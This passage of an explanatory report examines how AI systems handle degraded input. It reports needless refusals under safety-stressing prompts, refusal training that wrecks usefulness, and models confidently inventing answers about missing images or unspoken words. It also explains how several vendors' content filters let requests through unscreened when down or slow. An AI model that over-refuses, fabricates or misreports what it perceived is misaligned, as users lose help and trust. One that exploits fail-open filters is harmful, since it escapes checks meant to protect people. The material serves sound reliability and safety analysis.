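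Adding a written description of the background reduced needless refusals in all 12 models. Telling a model to work through the scene before deciding also helped, and cut GPT-Audio's needless refusals from 43% to 18%. Instructions that stressed safety generally raised refusals, in some cases to 100%.

The recordings in AOR-Bench were clear, but the results suggest that noise might make a model that uses background sound fail either open or closed, depending on which sounds the noise covers. If a running tap drowns out a child in the background, the model loses its reason for caution and fails open. If the tap instead drowns out farmyard sounds that would have reassured the model, it fails closed.

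Both studies also found that models use background sounds better when given a description of them in words. A system could describe the sounds first and then judge the request, much as Song and colleagues had models transcribe an image before judging it. But the researchers knew what was in each recording, while a real system would have to write its description from the noisy audio.

### Words that nobody said

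A transcription model such as Whisper may invent words when speech stops. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on both the sound and the text so far. If the sound contains no speech, the text so far has more influence. Whisper then falls back on its prior, in the sense used in the pill-bottle calculation, and can add a plausible sentence that nobody said.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured how often the Whisper transcriber invents text, using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained made-up phrases or sentences. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. Inventions were more common in recordings with a larger share of time without speech, which is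 typical of people with aphasia because they often pause for longer. The tests date from 2023, so the rates may not apply to current transcribers.

If Whisper transcribes a pause for breath as a violent sentence, a filter that reads the transcript could block the speaker. An assistant that works from transcripts could also act on a request that nobody made.

Models that take in sound directly can also answer without evidence. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) describes training three audio language models to abstain when a recording can't support an answer. The training adjusts a short sequence of numbers fed to the model with the question. After training, the models answered at most 6.7% of questions when the sound was fully masked, and at most 13.4% when the noise had 100 times the power of the original sound. They refused fewer than 0.3% of questions about clean recordings.

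Telling a model to abstain worked less well than training it to. Written instructions reduced unsupported answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, but they also made it refuse up to 33.4% of questions about clean recordings. But the trained models had an advantage because their training included both kinds of damage used in the test. There is only limited evidence that the training helps with other kinds. Echo, which was not included in the training, lowered one model's accuracy by 7.4 points before training and 4.1 points after.

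A short dropout can cause a different error. Many voice assistants treat silence as a sign that the user has finished. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the company's older voice models could mistake a pause or background noise for the end of a turn. A lost connection could presumably have the same effect. If someone asks, "Can I take two of these if I've already had four today?" and the connection fails after "these", the assistant receives what seems to be a complete, ordinary question. A transcript-based filter wouldn't catch the error because it receives the same shortened question.

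OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* that its newer model handles background noise and silence better. Developers can also instruct a voice agent to ask about unclear audio, but this helps only if the model detects the problem.

### Measuring understanding and safety together

Noise can make a model look safer than it is. If a model mishears a harmful request and gives a harmless answer to a different question, most tests count the reply as safe. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoided this by checking whether the model had understood each request and scoring only the replies where it had. They used 1,400 unsafe requests, all in one clear synthetic voice.

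| Response to unsafe requests that the model understood | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Gave a harmless answer without refusing | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Gave an unsafe answer | 9.9% | 11.4% |

Both models refused about half of the requests, but most of their other replies were harmless, so the refusal rate alone overstates how often they failed open. On controversial topics, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 10% of requests, but only 1% of its replies were unsafe.

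Aloufi and colleagues also found that safety was worse for speech than for text, by 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio on their relative measure. OpenAI found much smaller differences in refusals, as did Wang and colleagues, perhaps because they tested other models and measured safety differently. Like Song and colleagues' main comparison, Aloufi and colleagues' safety test left out harmless requests, so it can't be used to detect needless refusals or a shift in the refusal threshold.

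Very few studies vary audio quality and measure both safety and comprehension. *SpeechJBB* (2026) comes close, but it varies the language instead of the sound quality. Mixing two languages in a request made models worse at following harmless requests and slightly more likely to comply with harmful ones. This resembles what Song and colleagues found with degraded images, but static or a dropped connection might have a different effect. *AnchorPrompt* varies the noise, but it measures whether models answer questions about recordings, not whether they refuse harmful requests.

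A direct test would use matched harmful and harmless requests, recorded by people with a range of accents and speech patterns. Researchers would play each recording at several noise levels and with gaps of different lengths. In each condition, they would ask the model to repeat the request, count how many harmful and harmless requests it refuses, and run the same audio through the filter's transcriber. They would need to keep the recordings that Whisper gets wrong, because those are most likely to get past a transcript-based filter.

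## Do models notice when they cannot see?

Unless a system always answers or always withholds, it needs a way to recognise bad input. Suppose a developer tells the pill-bottle assistant to recommend asking a pharmacist whenever it can't read the label, but the assistant notices the problem in only 40% of unreadable photos. It will guess in the other 60%, so it mostly fails open even though the developer chose to fail closed.

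### Pictures that never arrived

Models often fail to flag a missing image, though it ought to be the easiest case to notice. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, on subjects such as X-rays, birds and number plates, and sent them with no picture attached to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

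The inventions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified a nonexistent tissue slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that advantage. Software that adds such a line before checking that the upload has finished could therefore cause mirages.

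Asadi and colleagues used the same line to ask Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. Published medical images may show disease more often than real patients' images do, which would bias the model toward diagnosing disease.

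This bias towards disease could send a healthy person to hospital because of a failed upload, even though it might look like caution. Models can also make the opposite error. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported that it showed no acute abnormality.

OpenAI has tested its own models by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so only 9% of the time. But the improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates for two later models:

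| Required format of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking answered | GPT-5.2 Thinking answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put the format instruction ahead of abstaining. This accounts for much of the gap between the two models, but GPT-5.2 still did worse when the format was lenient. GPT-5's 9% may come from a slightly different version of the test, so it isn't safe to compare it directly with the later figures. Asadi and colleagues found much higher rates, which also suggests that the questions and settings strongly affect the results.

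OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports another case in which a later model was worse at responding to a gap in its input. In health conversations, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. That test concerned missing facts, not missing images, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

Developers can handle missing images with two simple fixes. They can use ordinary software to check whether a file arrived and add a notice to the model's input if it didn't. They can also make "unreadable" a valid answer in any strict format, so that the model doesn't have to break one instruction to follow another.

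### Good scores without looking

Accuracy tests can hide this problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six standard image and video tests with the pictures removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

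A model can answer questions about a missing image by picking up on patterns in the questions and answer options. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that the model answers more conservatively when told the image is missing.

Removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image left only about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The fall exaggerates the problem, because this method also removes lucky guesses and leaves the questions that are hardest for models. But a developer who wants to know whether a model uses its camera still needs to test it without the camera.

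### Less evidence, fewer refusals

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying pictures. Some depend on facts outside the frame, such as what event a group of dogs in formal clothes is attending. Others rest on a false premise, refer vaguely to "the thing", or ask for a philosophical opinion. The 28 models tested refused only 21.3% of the questions on average. Llama-3.2-90B refused 55.3%, while QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, refused 7.4%.

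These rates are low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. A third of the questions were also subjective, such as whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging, and answering these does little harm.

Their test with damaged images is more relevant here. They took 1,000 of the questions, with 250 images, and gave them to five models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families:

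| Damage to the image | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (random speckle) | Generally fell, with the larger drop of the two kinds of noise |
| Poisson noise (grain like that in low-light photos) | Generally fell |
| Contrast cut to a fifth | Fell slightly in some models and rose noticeably in others |

The questions were unanswerable even from the clean images, so a model that refused with the clean image but answered with the noisy one became more willing to answer as its evidence got worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that noise leaves enough recognisable shapes for a model to base an answer on, while low contrast hides the details and prompts a refusal.

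They also expect models to refuse more often when an image is completely blank. The mirage results give little reason to expect this, although they come from different models and from missing images, which aren't quite the same as blank ones. The damage test also left out answerable questions, so it can't show whether noise made the models less able to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones or just more willing to answer.

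### Noticing without acting

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on questions about road scenes. They damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, lens obstruction and camera failure, and also replaced them with black frames. People's accuracy dropped sharply with damaged images, while most models' accuracy hardly changed.

The black frames suggest why. The table gives results for questions about what other road users are doing, where guessing among three options would score about 33%:

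| Model | Correct, clean image | Correct, black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean images. GPT-4o did as well without an image as with one, so it may have been using the image very little. The questions name the camera and give the object's position in the frame, which is often enough for a plausible guess. The lowest scores in the table could reflect better behaviour, because accuracy counts a refusal to choose as a wrong answer.

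Xie and colleagues then tested whether the models had noticed the damage. When a question mentioned the damage, for example by referring to "the snowy day", most models' accuracy fell. LLaVA-NeXT lost about 20 points on average, and in some replies it now said that the question couldn't be answered from the image. GPT-4o lost 13 points on dark images.

Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that models are aware of damage but mention it only when prompted. But mentioning the damage gives the model the information it was supposed to detect. A model might back down just as readily if a question mentioned snow on a clear day, so the test needs that comparison.

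Mentioning the damage barely changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy. But when Xie and colleagues asked directly what was wrong with the image, the 13-billion-parameter version correctly identified motion damage, such as motion blur, 80% of the time. It still answered "Going ahead" to the driving questions, whatever the image showed. It identified data transmission errors only 16% of the time.

LLaVA-1.5 therefore has two faults. It mostly fails to detect transmission errors, and it usually detects motion blur but doesn't change its answer, much as Gemini 3 Pro could recognise a child's voice and still respond as if to an adult.

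These faults need different repairs. Telling a model to abstain when an image is damaged won't help if it can't detect the damage. Such a model needs training on damaged images, or a separate detector. If the model does detect the damage, the developer can ask it in a separate step whether the image is good enough, and have ordinary software withhold the answer when it isn't. A developer can find out which fault a model has by showing it the same damaged photo twice, asking once about its quality and once about its content.

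The models in this study are now old. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes several newer driving tests, including one with 20 kinds of disturbance and another that uses real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

### Caution that isn't detection

Telling a model to be careful can make it abstain without making it better at recognising a poor image. Gupta and Chakraborty found that cautious instructions made models withhold answers they had just given about the same undamaged photo. To test whether those models were still using the photo, they compared it with a heavily blurred copy that kept the layout but lost the fine detail.

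A language model gives every possible next word a score before choosing one. Gupta and Chakraborty took the first word of the model's reply to the original photo and measured how its score changed when they substituted the blurred copy:

visual influence = word's score with the clean image − word's score with the blurred image

Gupta and Chakraborty calculated this at each layer. The photo still influenced the score when the model abstained, so the cautious instructions hadn't simply made the model ignore the photo. They conclude that the visual evidence remains available inside the model.

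The blur comparison shows that the photo affects the refusal, but not that the model has worked out the answer. This is because when a model abstains, the first word of its reply is usually the start of the refusal. Gupta and Chakraborty also report that visual influence weakened in the deeper layers of two of the three models when they abstained.

Their experiment with the pattern associated with abstaining provides better evidence. When they weakened it in Phi-3-Vision, correct answers on POPE, a test about objects in pictures, rose from 55% to 85%, and wrong answers fell from 9% to 5%. Phi-3-Vision must have had usable information about many of those pictures. But the extra answers Qwen3-VL gave on POPE after the same change were mostly guesses, so the conclusion holds much better for some models and tests than for others.

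Strengthening the pattern raised Qwen3-VL's abstentions on everyday questions from 32% to 45%. Correct answers fell by 12 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by only 1. About 7% of the model's answers had been wrong beforehand, so withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about as many wrong ones.

### Ways to detect a poor image

The simplest detector is a separate program that scores image quality before the model receives the photo. Cars can use separate detectors too, such as Tesla's visibility detector. Scoring the image separately works even if the model can't judge its own input, but the score measures how the image looks, not whether it has enough information to answer the question. The score would be misleading for both the dark photos that models read well and the glass-blurred ones they read badly.

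Quality scores can also conflict. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* reports scores for damaged images after a program had cleaned them. BRISQUE, which rates an image without access to the original, gave a better score to images cleaned of frost than to those cleaned of compression damage (18.3 against 19.8, where lower is better). But the frost images matched their originals much less closely, with a similarity of 0.72 against 0.90, and another score that doesn't use the original ranked the two sets in the opposite order.

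Even an accurate detector can cause many needless requests for new photos. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photos, 50 are unreadable, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the readable ones. It catches 45 unreadable photos and misses five, but it also flags 95 readable ones. If each flag leads to a request for a new photo, about two thirds of the requests are needless.

The developer also has to decide how much damage should make the system withhold an answer. In the same research, people answered roughly 80% of the questions correctly when both the picture and the wording were damaged. A system that withheld an answer at any sign of damage would therefore refuse many questions that a person could answer.

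Another option is to use the model's own confidence, but this works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration can get much worse when the image is damaged, as it did with Ferdous's darkened food photos. A cut-off on stated confidence chosen with sharp photos would then let most of the errors through.

Besides looking at a model's stated confidence, a developer can measure how far its top choice of next word leads the second, or how widely it spreads its probability over all possible words. Gupta and Chakraborty found that both measures were about the same whether their models answered or abstained. This shows that abstentions under cautious instructions don't follow the model's uncertainty very closely. The same measures might still predict errors, but testing that would require comparing right and wrong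 answers.

A system can also ask the same question about several altered copies of a photo, such as cropped or brightened versions, and treat the answer as unreliable if the replies differ. This should catch unstable guesses, but it would miss LLaVA-1.5's constant "Going ahead", because a model whose reply doesn't depend on the image will give the same reply for every copy.

Asadi and colleagues recommend the opposite comparison, asking the same question with and without the image. If the answer stays the same, the image may have contributed nothing. They report a companion study in which a system that combined this comparison with rephrased questions and checks between different kinds of data cut the mirage rate of a set of heart-imaging models to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

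This comparison can raise false alarms and miss real errors. Some questions give away the answer, so a correct reply based on a good photo may be the same as the reply without it. Four models kept most of their accuracy without the pictures, so such false alarms could be common. A blurred label might lead the model to read 50 mg as 5 mg, and the check would pass that answer because it does depend on the photo. The comparison also requires at least one extra run of the model for each question.

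If the model marked unreadable characters as it transcribed text, the transcript would also show where the gap is, so the assistant could ask for a close-up of the strength instead of another photo of the whole bottle. But models may fill gaps instead of marking them. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to transcribe a handwritten note that didn't exist, it produced a reminder to check the date on the milk. Asking a model to transcribe is therefore not a safeguard by itself. The model would need training on partly unreadable text, and a fair test would count both how often it invents a reading for an unreadable character and how often it marks a readable one as unreadable.

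### Training a model to abstain

Training can make models refuse unanswerable questions far more often. Zhu and colleagues trained several small models on examples of good refusals mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. InternVL2.5-8B then refused 96% of a new set of unanswerable questions, up from 13%. Its score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, fell from 53.2% to 51.4%.

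However, its refusals became worse at explaining what was wrong, with their average score for this falling from 5.1 to 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhu and colleagues use scores of 1 to 3 for refusals with little or no explanation. A user who hears only "I can't answer that" won't know whether to move closer, turn on a light or give up.

Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions can also make it much less useful. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one collection of images and tested it on unanswerable questions about another. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, it refused 99.9% of these questions. But its MMMU score fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, perhaps because it had started refusing answerable questions too. With a variant of the same method, the model refused 98.5% of the unanswerable questions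 and scored 51.2% on MMMU. A developer who compared only refusal rates would have chosen the first version despite its much lower MMMU score.

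## What do deployed assistants and safety filters do by default?

Published defaults for handling poor input vary widely across assistants and safety filters. OpenAI recommends that voice agents ask callers to repeat unclear speech. Microsoft and Google let requests through unchecked when certain safety filters stop working.

These documents set out a policy, which a model may or may not follow. In 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, already included an instruction to express uncertainty. Yet GPT-5.2, released that December, still answered most questions about missing charts.

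### Unclear speech

Developers use OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 to build voice agents, such as one that looks up orders over the phone. In its guide to writing instructions for the model, OpenAI recommends that the agent respond only to clear speech or text. If speech is noisy or partly cut off, or the model isn't sure of the exact words, the agent should ask the caller to repeat it, without guessing, calling any tools or trying to reason out the missing words. For example, if a caller says "Check order three one" and the line cuts out, the agent should explain that it heard only part of the number and ask for it digit by digit, instead of looking up order 31.

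Voice agents tend to reply to whatever they hear, so OpenAI also suggests giving them a tool that does nothing. The agent calls it to end its turn without replying when the latest audio is silence, hold music, a television or people talking among themselves. If someone is clearly speaking to the agent but the words are unintelligible, it should ask for clarification.

The sample instructions for these two situations conflict. One treats silence as unclear audio, so the agent should ask a question, while the other instructs the agent to stay quiet during silence and not to say "I didn't catch that". A developer who copies both gives the agent conflicting instructions, which OpenAI warns in the same guide do more harm with this model than with earlier ones.

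Staying quiet isn't always cautious either. A voice agent that mistakes the thud and garbled shout in the kitchen for a television will say nothing, and so fail open. OpenAI's sample rule lets the agent speak again when a user asks for help, but the agent first has to recognise the shout as a request.

For requests that the agent has understood, OpenAI recommends more caution as mistakes become more serious:

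| What the agent is about to do | Recommended default |
|---|---|
| Look up something low-risk | Act once the request is clear and complete |
| Look up a record by an exact number | Confirm the number first |
| Send a message | Draft or summarise it first |
| Change an account | Confirm first |
| Buy, cancel or pay | Confirm the amount, the target and the consequence |
| Do something irreversible or high-impact | Get explicit confirmation, and offer to escalate where appropriate |

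This resembles the threshold t from the pill-bottle calculation, which falls as the harm from a mistake grows. But OpenAI's scale doesn't use probabilities, so a caller on a perfect line still has to confirm a payment of $248.16. The agent should confirm an order number digit by digit, because reading it as one large number can hide an error. Asking directly whether the number is right is also safer than mentioning it in passing, since Skantze's users seldom corrected mistakes that a system repeated that way.

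The developer has to write these rules into the agent's instructions. OpenAI advises starting with a minimal set and adding rules only for behaviour that fails in testing, so a developer who tests in a quiet office may never add one about noise. OpenAI warns that without clear rules, the agent may call tools too early or ask needless questions. It also found that changing one word in an instruction, from "inaudible" to "unintelligible", improved how a model handled noisy input.

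OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (February 2026) is earlier and less prescriptive. It lets the developer choose whether the agent asks for clarification or repeats its last question. For agents that ask permission too often, it also includes a sample instruction to call tools without asking for confirmation.

OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* tells developers to add the rules on noise and unclear details only if testing shows a need. The rule on unclear details is also narrower than the one for gpt-realtime-2. It covers important names, dates and numbers, and the agent asks only about the doubtful part, such as whether the last letter was B or D.

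The bigger difference is who enforces confirmations. The sample instructions for gpt-realtime-2 tell the model to wait for a clear yes before charging a card. With GPT-Live, the developer's software checks permissions and confirmations before carrying out an action. The model could still mishear a "no" as a "yes", but it can't skip the check.

Interrupting GPT-Live doesn't cancel background work it has already started. OpenAI tells developers to treat "Stop talking" and "Cancel my booking" as separate requests. If noise covers the words "my booking" and the model registers only an interruption, it may stop talking while the booking goes through.

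### Unclear pictures

Anthropic's developer documentation warns that Claude may make mistakes or invent details when an image is low-quality, rotated or very small (under 200 pixels). Google advises developers using Gemini to send clear, upright images. Neither piece of advice covers what the model should do with a bad image, so a developer who wants the assistant to ask for a better photo has to add that rule.

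According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 with vision, Be My Eyes, an app that describes pictures for blind people, cautioned users not to rely on its AI feature for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The warning applies however good the photo is, but it doesn't stop the app from answering, so someone who ignores it may still get a best guess.

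### What the model-behaviour documents ask for

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a request from carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user, and ask questions where appropriate. The measures for limiting bad execution, such as giving an incorrect medication dose, include expressing uncertainty. With the blurred pill bottle, the request is clear and the danger is a wrong dose, so a literal reading of the Spec favours a hedged answer, although asking for another photo would usually be better.

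The first version, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking can't settle what to do about the blurred label, because withholding an answer is worse than being right but better than being wrong. The choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how much worse one is than another, and the ranking doesn't include either.

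Asking questions and expressing uncertainty are also fairly weak requirements. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, lists both as "guideline-level", meaning they are defaults that a developer's or user's instructions can override. This may help explain GPT-5.2's answers about missing charts, because the direct instruction "Only output an integer" outranks a guideline.

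Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, mostly covers factors to weigh instead of fixed rules. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand most situations well enough to construct any rules the company might write. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists calibration among the constitution's standards of honesty, so Claude should sound no more certain about a smeared label than the evidence allows.

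Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't treat refusing as automatically safe. *Claude's Constitution*, by hugobowne, quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls the risks of excessive caution "just as real" as the risk of harm or dishonesty. That fits the decision theory, which weighs both risks, but a developer can't predict from it what Claude will do with a particular bad photo. hugobowne also describes evaluations that Anthropic publishes to show where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution.

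### Uncertain age

OpenAI has a firmer default of applying the under-18 experience when it isn't confident of a user's age or has incomplete information. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active and what age they gave. Adults can get the full version back by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

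This default is conservative and relies on a weak signal, and the pill-bottle calculation supports it fairly well. The under-18 version still answers most questions, so the loss to a misjudged adult (R) is usually small, while the harm to a misjudged child (H) could be severe. Proving one's age, like sending a better photo, takes some trouble but normally settles the question. Some adults will mind a great deal, though, because they have to hand over a picture of their face to use a service they may be paying for.

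### When the filter itself fails

Azure's content filter fails open when it is down or too slow, and an application can easily miss this. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the unfiltered response carries the same success code as a filtered one and differs only in having an error message in the content_filter_results field.

Microsoft lets only approved customers turn these filters off, but a timeout has the same effect for everyone and needs no approval.

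To fail closed, the application itself has to withhold the reply until the filter's results arrive, so it can't show the text word by word as the model writes it. Then it has to check that the filter ran. Microsoft advises looking for the error message, but an application can go further and require the filter's results. In the example in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, a filtered response gives a severity level for each of the filter's four kinds of harmful content, for both the prompt and the reply. The application could show the reply only if all eight levels are present.

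This stricter check follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission. It would also catch failures nobody anticipated, such as a response with neither results nor an error message. When the check fails, the application can try again, use a second filter or tell the user that it can't answer right now. The application should run the same check before acting on anything the model proposes.

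Even a working filter doesn't check all content. Microsoft excludes the prompts and outputs of audio models such as Whisper from filtering. An AI agent's filter settings also replace the settings of the model it uses. If the agent's settings leave out tool calls, the filter won't scan them, however strict the model's settings are.

Google has a similar default for Model Armor, a filter that screens prompts to Gemini models and the models' replies. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and carries on if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, temporarily unreachable or in error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and replies, and says it built the integration for high availability. But a request fails if the platform sends it to a region that lacks the customer's template of filter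 settings.

Google's version is harder for an application to detect. Customers have to turn on logging to see the screening results. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, warns that a normal reply doesn't prove any screening took place. To fail closed, a customer can call Model Armor separately and wait for a clean result before sending the prompt to the model, then screen the reply the same way.

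When a customer turns on Model Armor for a whole project, it starts in a mode that inspects content but doesn't block violations, so violations can get through even when it is running normally. The integration also can't screen uploaded files such as PDFs.

OpenAI's open-source package Guardrails runs safety checks around a model. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the default is "Fail-Safe Mode", which lets a request continue if a check can't run. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error. OpenAI uses these terms as locksmiths do, so its fail-safe mode does the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

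In the default mode, a check that couldn't run returns the same result as one that found nothing wrong. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, a settings mistake that, unlike an outage, won't go away on its own. A developer who mistypes the name could therefore have a check that never runs but always returns a passing result.

*ApplyGuardrail*, a document from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes a service that checks text for an application. If the service is unavailable or the customer has exceeded a quota, it returns an error, and the application must then decide whether to stop or continue without the check.

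Amazon also lets developers choose whether users see text while a check is still running. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud documentation, describes a default mode that holds each part of a reply until the filter has scanned it. An optional faster mode sends the text immediately and scans it afterwards, so harmful text may appear before the filter blocks the rest.

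Many companies reach these filters through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the AI providers and has its own default. A gateway from the software company MuleSoft rejects a request if Amazon's filter hasn't responded within five seconds, unless an operator has turned on a setting called "Fail Open". According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, the open-source gateway LiteLLM also rejects requests by default if Google's filter, Model Armor, has an error. Google's own integration with Model Armor fails open instead.

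LiteLLM also blocks attachments that Model Armor can't scan. LiteLLM's *Model Armor* gives the example of a file that is about 5 MB, over the filter's limit of about 4 MB. A sharp scan of a long letter can easily be that large, so LiteLLM might reject it and accept a blurrier, smaller one.

The table compares these defaults. "Operator" means the company or developer that builds on the product.

| Product | Trigger | Default | Does the user find out? | Can the operator change it? |
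|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-2 (recommended rules) | Unclear speech to the agent | Ask the caller to repeat it | Yes | Yes, by rewriting the rule |
| gpt-realtime-2 (recommended rules) | Sound not meant for the agent | Stay silent | No | Yes, by rewriting the rule |
| ChatGPT | Uncertain age | Under-18 experience | Yes, in account settings | No operator, but adults can prove their age |
| Azure content filter | Filter down or too slow | Continue unfiltered | Only if the application reports it | The application can withhold the reply |
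| Model Armor in Google's platform | Filter unreachable or in error | Continue unscreened | No | By calling the filter separately |
| OpenAI Guardrails | A check can't run | Continue | No | Yes, with one setting |
| Amazon's filter, called directly | Service unavailable | Return an error to the application | Depends on the application | Yes, in the application |
| MuleSoft gateway | Amazon's filter fails or times out | Reject the request | Yes, if the application shows the error | Yes, with one setting |
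| LiteLLM gateway | Model Armor error | Reject the request | Yes, if the application shows the error | Yes, with one setting |

### Why ask about a word but run without a filter?

OpenAI recommends that a voice agent stop and ask when a single digit is missing, but its Guardrails package continues by default when an entire safety check is unavailable. One good reason for the difference is that a caller can repeat a number in a couple of seconds but can't repair a filter. A filter outage can also affect every customer at once, and if the filter fails closed, the whole service goes down.

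A longer or wider outage multiplies the harmful replies as well as the needless refusals, so the balance for each request stays the same, and the number of people affected is a weaker argument than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and only the filter would have stopped it. Continuing without the filter is better if letting that request through is less than 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. This is probably true for a recipe app, but perhaps not for a service that talks to children about self-harm. A filter that serves both should at least let each operator choose whether to continue without it.

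These defaults probably also depend on how noticeable each kind of failure is. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people notice a wrongful refusal much sooner than a wrongful permission. A provider therefore hears about an outage within minutes but may never hear about an unfiltered reply. A voice agent that looks up the wrong order annoys the caller immediately, which gives its developer a reason to make it check with the caller first.

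### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether a system should fail open or closed. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article doesn't define "fail-safe".

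Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, comes closer to an answer. It describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or the system goes outside set limits. This leans towards stopping, but a recital only helps courts interpret the law and creates no duty by itself. It also offers little guidance for a system with no safe way to stop, like the robot carrying hot oil.

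Most general chat assistants aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 15 would cover the pill-bottle assistant only if it fell into a high-risk category, as some medical devices do. Article 13 would then require the provider to tell the organisations using it about known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A provider that knew blurred labels caused errors would have to disclose this but could still let the assistant guess.

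## What should a vehicle or robot do when sensors fail while it is moving?

An assistant can usually leave things as they were by withholding an answer, but a moving car has no such option. At 70 mph it covers about 31 metres every second, so whatever it does after losing its cameras, including braking, affects where it ends up and what might hit it. Stopping has its own risks and is very dangerous in a fast lane.

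This changes the pill-bottle threshold, which was about 2% when a needless refusal counted as 1 unit of harm and a harmful answer as 50. If a needless stop in a busy lane counts as 10 on the same scale, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17%. In an empty car park, the same stop might do almost no harm. A moving system therefore needs a threshold that changes with its surroundings, and it has to apply that threshold while its last clear image goes out of date.

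A car can also slow down, which is often better than stopping or continuing at the same speed. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking on a dry road, a car whose sensors reach 50 metres ahead can stop within that distance from about 45 mph. If fog cuts the range to 20 metres, the limit is about 25 mph. But the car can only choose the right speed if it can estimate how far its sensors currently reach.

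### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Regulators and engineers mostly take their terms for automated driving from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. In J3016, fallback is the response when an automated system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person may take over the driving, or either the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

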